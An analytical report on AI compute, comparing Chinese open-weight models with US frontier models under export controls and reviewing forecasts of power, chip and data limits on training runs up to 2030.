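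Renting abroad was probably a much larger source of compute than buying licensed chips. The Vanguard's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies that the new rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the latest quarter, or less than $10 billion a year at that rate. The difference is large, though some of the threatened revenue may come from data centres that only partly serve Chinese companies.

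### How far behind their models are

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day, it found the last date when the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It considered a closed model clearly better if it scored higher in more than 95% of recalculations with randomly resampled test results.

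This test favors the open models, because the less certain the scores are, the sooner an open model counts as having caught up. When Epoch AI required the open model's own score to be higher, the gap grew to six months. The average difference on any given day was 8 ECI points. Ten times the training compute adds about 15 points, so 8 points correspond to about 3.4 times as much compute.

Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and that the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

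The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the gap in hacking skills between open-weight and closed models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier.

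AISI also tested the models in a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leader in hacking skills even when it was released. AISI considers these results weaker evidence because it used only a few such networks, and a model may stall because it plans badly over long tasks rather than because it lacks hacking skills.

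This gap of four to seven months is smaller than the six to ten months AISI measured for most of 2025. But two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large gains in April 2026, and neither Chinese model had matched them. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the gap for the newer GLM-5.3 at six to seven months on its index of hacking skills. The two organisations use different tests, so it's unclear whether the gap has widened again.

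A short delay can also mean a large difference in ability when the leaders are improving quickly. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined measure, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older. The best closed model already scored 60 (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*).

### Larger gaps on private tests

Developers can train on the questions in public tests, or on very similar ones, even by accident. *How far behind are open models* (2026) therefore compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't easily see. For each of 17 tests, it measures how long open models took to match a given score after a closed model first reached it. The gap was four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Counting only Chinese open models gave nearly the same results from July 2024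 onwards.

The private tests may exaggerate the gap somewhat. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose software can make the models perform slightly worse. Some makers of closed models may also have had access to the private questions. Even so, on both kinds of test the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

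Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, shows how much the choice of test can matter. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, and Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* concluded from the release materials that the gap had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from six to nine. But when AISI and its US counterpart then tested how far K3 could exploit 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser, it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Hacking may be an unusual weakness of K3's, but the result is a reason not to rely on benchmarks that developers choose themselves.

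### How much less compute they use

The difference in compute is much larger than 3.4-fold. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Export controls are only part of the reason, because both Chinese companies are small and have much less money. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the effect of having less compute than about the effect of the controls.

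Estimates for individual models give a similar ratio. Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, took about 5.8e24 FLOP to train and scored 148 on the ECI. GPT-5 had scored 150 less than six months earlier with an estimated 6.6e25 FLOP, 11 times as much. DeepSeek-R1 used about 4e24 FLOP, compared with perhaps 4e25 for OpenAI's o1. The estimates for both OpenAI models are speculative because the company didn't publish their training compute.

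Chinese executives say that limited compute puts them at a disadvantage. Tang Jie of Z.ai said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that when the US restricted the use of overseas data centres, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". Tencent would benefit from looser rules, so Lau had a reason to emphasise the harm. DeepSeek's and Z.ai's technical reports describe more specific obstacles, such as slow links between chips, and training chips that sit idle until rollouts finish.

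### What makes up for the missing compute

These developers match older American models with roughly a tenth of the compute. Part of the saving comes from training later, when methods have improved. The table shows how much of a tenfold difference remains after accounting for a given delay. The middle columns use Anson Ho's best guess of tenfold algorithmic progress a year, and the last column assumes threefold progress.

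| Delay | Saving from the delay | Saving still needed | Saving still needed at threefold progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2-fold | 4.6-fold | 6.9-fold |
| 7 months | 3.8-fold | 2.6-fold | 5.3-fold |
| 9 months | 5.6-fold | 1.8-fold | 4.4-fold |

If Chinese developers achieve the rest through better methods of their own, compute matters less than the leaders' spending suggests. Some evidence suggests they do. DeepSeek invented a form of attention that needs less memory and an RL method that others now use, and a company with few chips has a strong reason to look for such savings. But Epoch AI doubts that developers with less compute innovate faster overall. Google and OpenAI developed modern Transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. They can also adopt DeepSeek's published methods, and a method that helps both sides equally leaves a tenfold difference unchanged.

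Followers can also copy the leaders' methods. After OpenAI released o1, several other developers built reasoning models within months, in some cases with much less compute. But copying has not replaced research, as Z.ai and MiniMax still used most of their research compute for experiments and other work rather than final training runs.

Distillation, or training on the output of a stronger model, probably helps followers more than leaders, because the leaders have no stronger model to learn from. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way, far more than the 4 billion or so that are enough to pass on much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1 to another model. Very small models gain less. On the AIME math competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a 32-billion-parameter model trained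 on its output scored 72.6%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained the same way scored only 28.9%.

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation makes training several times more efficient, but less than ten times. The evidence is limited. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, but other improvements contributed to that saving. A several-fold gain would cover most of the savings still needed in the table, so Chinese developers would not need much better methods to keep the gap short.

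Some Chinese developers also had better chips than the export rules would suggest. Before training, software fills a model with random numbers in a pattern that depends on how many processor cores the chip has, and traces of the pattern survive in the finished model. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reports traces of Blackwell chips in six models released by DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group since April 2026. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. It can't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the rules. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* cites Tom's Hardware's finding that renting Blackwell chips abroad was apparently legal at the time.

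Because Chinese developers had access to Blackwell chips, the controls reduced their compute less than intended. That access doesn't explain how they matched other models with a tenth of the compute, since FLOP estimates count an operation the same on any chip. But the estimates cover only final runs, and rented chips may also have supplied compute for experiments that outsiders can't count. Chinese developers also didn't need the newest chips to stay close. The latest Z.ai models that Unemployment Labs could read still matched Nvidia's older Hopper generation, yet Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better than V4-Pro in AISI's tests.

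### Why leading takes more compute than following

A developer at the frontier has to spend compute on ideas that fail. Suppose it tests 20 ideas, each using a fifth of the compute of a final training run, and only one works. The tests use as much compute as four final runs, so the new model takes five runs' worth in total. A follower that learns which idea worked can test that one alone and then train its model, using 1.2 runs' worth. The follower needs about a quarter as much compute, but only because the leader has already run the other 19 tests.

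Testing takes even more compute when an idea works well only in large runs, as the switch to the Transformer did. Leaders also can't rely on distillation. So a follower that stays four months behind with a tenth of the leader's compute has not shown that it could take the lead with that much. Since 2023, every model at the top of the ECI has come from the United States. That fits the view that leading takes more compute, though American companies also pay higher salaries and attract many of the best researchers.

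Two recent changes may reduce the followers' advantages. The US rule on overseas data centres could cut off their access to rented chips, and leading developers have begun to restrict access to some of their strongest models, which leaves followers less output to learn from. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much within two to three years, but is less sure about the longer term because China may catch up in making its own chips. If the gap stays short even after Chinese developers lose access to rented chips and the best models' output, that would be much stronger evidence that good methods can replace compute.

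## Forecasts and developers' statements about what runs short first

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* compared the main limits on training in a single unit, FLOP. It estimated how much power, how many chips and how much data one developer could obtain by 2030, then calculated the largest training run each amount would allow. It also calculated the largest run that latency would allow.

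### Four limits in one unit

For power, Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, whose 16,000 H100s needed about 27 megawatts, including servers and cooling. A run of 2e29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and training runs to last three times as long. The power needed would then be

27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 GW

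US data centres had a capacity of about 40 gigawatts, which would reach 90 gigawatts by 2030 if it grew 15% a year. Other uses, such as websites and ordinary cloud computing, would take 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. If the largest developer had a third of that and put 80% of its share into one training run, the run could draw 8 gigawatts across several sites. A single site would probably have 1 to 5 gigawatts.

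Epoch AI expected annual production of AI chips to grow by 30 to 100%, in line with plans for advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. After subtracting the chips that competitors would own and those serving users, it gave a middle estimate of about 100 million H100-equivalents available for the largest run. A run of 2e29 FLOP needs only about 20 million.

For data, Epoch AI added images and video to the 500 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web. The internet holds roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens for each image or second, they would add about 400 trillion tokens. With 20 tokens per parameter,

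largest run in FLOP = 6 × (tokens/20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

Data has the widest range in the table because the formula squares the number of tokens, so a 50-fold uncertainty about usable data becomes a 2,500-fold uncertainty about the size of the run. The latency range comes from the minimum time chips need for each training step.

| Limit | Available to one run by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
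|---|---|---|
| Power, one site | 1–5 GW | 1e28–3e29 |
| Power, several sites | 2–45 GW | 2e28–2e30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29–5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion–20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28–2e32 |
| Latency | | 3e30–1e32 |

Epoch AI combined the limits in a simulation that drew each uncertain number from a range of values. The simulation linked some of these numbers, since if AI chip production grows quickly, power supply probably will too. Power was likely to run short first, followed by chips, and a training run of 2e29 FLOP was likely to be possible by 2030. The historical trend led to the same figure, since the largest runs of 2024 used about 5e25 FLOP and six more years of fourfold annual growth give 2e29. Epoch AI therefore expected no physical shortage to interrupt the trend before 2030, provided someone would pay hundreds of billions of dollars for the chips.

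The input that runs short first isn't always the hardest to expand. Companies can build gas and solar plants in under two years, and Epoch AI estimated that power equipment would add only about 40% to the cost of the chips by 2030. Chip factories need more specialised workers and equipment than power plants do. But new transmission lines take about ten years, and Epoch AI assumed that power would grow no faster than utilities and analysts were forecasting.

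### How the assumptions had held up by late 2026

The computing power of the chips produced each year has grown about 2.5-fold annually since 2024, close to the middle of the range Epoch AI expected. Epoch AI forecast that the number of chips would grow by 30 to 100% a year and assumed that new chips would be 44% faster each year, which together mean 1.9 to 2.9 times as much computing power. If sales continue to grow 2.5-fold a year from 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, they will pass 200 million in 2028. Epoch AI had thought that production of about 100 million by 2030 would be enough for a developer with a fifth of the supply to attempt 2e29 FLOP. The memory shortage could still slow this growth.

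Chips are scarcer than power in 2026, which reverses the order of the first two limits, at least for now. This fits Epoch AI's view that power is easier to expand. Power could still run short later, because the largest training run of 2030 would need many times as much as any run so far.

The assumption that training runs will get longer looks weakest. Epoch AI itself reported a year later that frontier runs seemed to have settled at around two months. If a 2e29 FLOP run in 2030 lasts no longer than Llama 3.1's 72 days, it would require about 17 gigawatts instead of 6. That is about twice the 8 gigawatts that Epoch AI expected the largest developer to have.

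Epoch AI also assumed that one run could use about a quarter of the world's AI chips. It later estimated that frontier runs use about 2.5% of them. A developer could concentrate its chips on one run, but it would have to give up experiments and customers. OpenAI spent only about 7% of its compute budget on final runs in 2024. The forecast therefore describes what a determined developer could do, which may be much more than any developer chooses to do.

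The data estimate came out a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. It relied on images and video to supplement text, and Epoch AI left out synthetic data because the evidence for it was mixed. Developers have since put much of their additional effort into RL and synthetic text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a pre-training run of 2e29 FLOP would need about 800 trillion tokens, more than 20 times the 36 trillion that Alibaba reported for Qwen3. A run that large is much more likely to include RL than to be pre-training alone.

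In 2024, Epoch AI was not sure that developers could raise enough money to keep scaling, but so far they have. It suggested that investors might be convinced if models like GPT-5 earned more than $20 billion in their first year. By May 2026, Anthropic's revenue alone had reached an annual rate of more than $40 billion. The largest training runs of 2025 used roughly 5e26 FLOP, more than the 2e26 that fourfold annual growth implied.

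### Later projections to 2030

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues collected data on 500 large AI systems and fitted trends to those that ranked among the ten fastest when they opened. Each year, the speed of these systems grew 2.5-fold, their cost 1.9-fold and their power use twofold. More chips and faster chips contributed about equally to the growth in speed.

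EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which the electricity industry's research institute produced with Epoch AI, looks at the power needed for the largest training run. Power grows more slowly than compute if runs get longer and hardware becomes more efficient:

growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in duration × growth in efficiency)

EPRI assumed compute would grow about 4.2-fold a year, duration by 10 to 20% and efficiency by 33 to 52%. At the middle values, power would grow about 2.6-fold a year (4.2 / (1.15 × 1.42)), from around 100 megawatts in early 2025.

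Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned, projects all the main trends together. The table compares its projections with those of the 2024 study.

| Projection | Assumed yearly growth | Largest run or system in 2030 | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Training compute, 4-fold | 2e29 FLOP | 6 GW |
| Pilz and colleagues | Speed of leading system, 2.5-fold | 2 million chips, $200 billion | 9 GW |
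| EPRI | Training compute, 4.2-fold | | 4–16 GW |
| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | Training compute, 4- to 5-fold | 1e29 FLOP | About 10 GW |

The projections agree closely, but they aren't independent. Epoch AI staff worked on all of them and used overlapping data.

Pilz and colleagues expected power to become the main constraint, because 9 gigawatts is the output of about nine nuclear reactors and no industrial site uses that much. Two million chips would be 1% to 27% of 2030 production, which they considered feasible. They expected developers to respond to the power shortage by spreading training over several sites.

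Their trend has been too slow so far. It projects that the leading system will have 500,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026 and a million in June 2027. Colossus 2 already has about 1.5 million, which the trend would not reach until late 2027. (The two counts measure chip speed slightly differently.) Their cost estimate has been more accurate. They expected a one-gigawatt system in 2027 to cost about $35 billion, with $25 billion for hardware and about $10 billion for the building, which is close to Epoch AI's more recent figure of $38 billion.

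EPRI's figure of 4 to 16 gigawatts is a forecast of demand, and EPRI did not estimate how much power utilities could deliver. It says it is unclear whether 10-gigawatt training runs will be feasible by 2030, even across several sites. It also argues that fourfold growth in compute must slow, "almost certainly by the 2030s". Costs and power needs are both roughly doubling each year, and another decade of that would multiply them by about a thousand. Utilities have reason to welcome forecasts of high demand, which help them justify new power stations, but EPRI states its assumptions clearly enough for others to change them.

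*AI in 2030* addresses most directly whether compute or data is the tighter limit. Epoch AI expects developers to run out of unused public text before 2030, possibly before 2027, but still considers compute the tighter limit, mainly because reasoning training turns compute into data. DeepSeek probably needed only tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers to train R1, and the model generated trillions of tokens while practising on them. The argument is good for math and programming, where a program can check the answer, but weaker for work that is hard to score.

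By the report's own growth rates, a thousandfold increase in the largest run by 2030 would far outpace the world's installed AI compute, which Epoch AI expected to grow 2.3-fold a year, or about 64-fold in five years. If runs stay the same length and the largest uses 2.5% of the world's chips today, the largest in 2030 would need 39%. Even if installed compute grows 2.6-fold a year, closer to the recent pace of chip sales, the share would be 21%. One developer might secure a share that large, but several competing developers could not all do so.

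Epoch AI names investment as the largest uncertainty, because continued scaling depends on investors expecting large enough returns. Google, which commissioned the work, has an interest in the conclusion that scaling can continue, because it trains frontier models and rents out chips. The 2024 study reached much the same conclusion, so Google's commission probably had little effect on the findings.

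### Forecasts of slower growth

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the growth in frontier training compute since 2020 to longer training runs. This source of growth can't continue for long, because a competitor that starts later with better chips and methods can finish before a run that takes much longer than a year. If runs stop getting longer, Epoch AI's estimates imply that the growth in training compute would fall from 4.8-fold a year to around 3-fold, unless developers build clusters faster. This slowdown may have already begun, since frontier runs are steady at about two months.

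Larger projects also take longer to complete. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that investors will be reluctant to commit hundreds of billions of dollars at once. They will instead pay for one increase and see how much the resulting product earns before deciding on the next. If compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. If each new project took a year longer and investors waited for its results, a tenfold increase would take 29 months, and growth would fall to about 2.6-fold a year. Lenders have been ready to finance Anthropic's expansion in advance, which suggests that investors have so far been less cautious than predicted.

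The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* puts the turning point later. It compares the system that trained GPT-4 in 2022, which had about 24,000 A100 chips, with a site in Abilene, Texas, planned to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026. The raw speed of the Abilene site would be about 160 times higher, an increase of 3.55-fold a year. The post expects slower growth once this expansion ends. It also warns of a shortage of training text for mixture-of-experts models, which need more text for the same compute.

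In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated how slower compute growth would affect AI capabilities. They used the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months.

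Whitfill and colleagues assumed that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, A. Efficiency in turn improves through experiments:

rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments, λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast. When training and experimental compute grow together, this leads to

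growth in time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in compute

where γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Compute counts twice in this formula, once for training the model and once for finding better methods.

Comparisons of differently sized models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families tested whether γ is constant. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon within families, and 95% after a correction for models trained on too much or too little text. The gains seemed to level off among the largest models, and two families are too few to establish whether γ is constant.

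The forecast uses OpenAI's 2025 projection of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. Models would then reach a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At a success rate of 80% instead of 50%, they would reach the same milestone seven years later than if the trend continued. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. For instance, if the doubling time rises from 7 to 14 months, a milestone one doubling away arrives 7 months late, while a milestone five doublings away arrives 35 months late.

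The strict link between compute and capability has not held recently. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Under the formula, that pace would have required compute growth to rise from about fivefold a year to more than fortyfold, but compute did not grow nearly that fast. RL probably explains part of the difference. The 2033 forecast therefore looks too late, although a slowdown in compute could still cause a long delay relative to the trend without it.

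Whitfill and colleagues also treat experimental compute as the only input to research. This assumption is close to Whitfill and Wu's estimate that compute and researchers are near-perfect complements, and it rules out an acceleration driven by AI systems doing the research. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the formula, slower growth in compute did less harm as long as the number of researchers kept growing quickly. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Forethought presents as a rough research note, argues instead that there is a good chance AI systems could accelerate research even with a fixed amount of hardware. The disagreement is about whether better ideas and more careful choice of experiments can replace large experiments, which the statistical evidence has not settled.

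### What developers say, and what they have to gain

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that progress depends on a few inputs and that clever new methods matter much less. He first wrote down this view, which he calls the big blob of compute hypothesis, in 2017 while working at OpenAI, and he restated it in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The inputs he lists include the amount of compute, the length of training, and the quantity, quality and breadth of the data. They also include methods that keep the calculations numerically stable and a training objective that keeps working at larger scale, such as next-token prediction or RL.

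The hypothesis includes data and a scalable objective as limits alongside compute, but it implies that a lack of new ideas is not holding AI back. EPRI notes that Amodei also expected developers to scale up RL quickly, possibly with millions of chips.

Amodei benefits when investors believe him, because Anthropic needs them to pay for enormous amounts of compute. Still, he held the same view four years before Anthropic existed, and the company now spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure. This is good evidence that he is sincere, though he could still be wrong.

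Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now leads the start-up Safe Superintelligence, thinks research ideas have become the scarce input. He said in 2024 that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. In a November 2025 interview, also with Patel, he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said AI was returning to an age of research. He argued that every large company now follows a similar recipe and that models still generalise much worse than people do. He also pointed out that important discoveries had needed little hardware, giving the example of the original Transformer experiments, which used no more than 64 chips.

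The Transformer example is less convincing than it seems because Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over older designs grows with compute. Researchers who can run only small experiments may therefore discover a good idea without seeing how good it is. Epoch AI accepts in *AI in 2030* that advanced AI may need new methods, but notes that several leading researchers expect people to find them faster than companies can build the necessary hardware. Sutskever expects the ideas to take longer, but if these researchers are right, compute remains the limit even though ideas are essential.

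Sutskever's company has much less compute than OpenAI or Anthropic, so it looks like a better investment if ideas matter more than chips. But he helped establish scaling, and his statement carries some weight because he is abandoning a view that made his reputation.

There is less reason to doubt the OpenAI staff who said that data had limited GPT-4.5, because their company doesn't sell training data and they were admitting a difficulty with their own product. Mechanize sells RL environments, so its claims call for more caution, although buyers also say good tasks are scarce. Sam Altman's warning that chipmakers may be counting the same demand several times is more credible because it goes against his interest, as OpenAI would benefit if they built too many factories. Ord, who expects further gains from RL to become very expensive, has no chips or models to sell, but he also can't see the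 companies' private results.

Surveys depend less on one speaker's interests. *The Main Resource is the Human* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports a survey of more than 400 AI researchers. They were more likely to name talent than compute as the main constraint on their work, and more likely to put hiring first if they received more money. The survey predates the rapid growth in AI spending that followed ChatGPT, and many respondents were academics whose projects needed few chips, so their answers are weak evidence about companies that train frontier models. The survey of research managers that Cunningham and colleagues suggest would be more informative.
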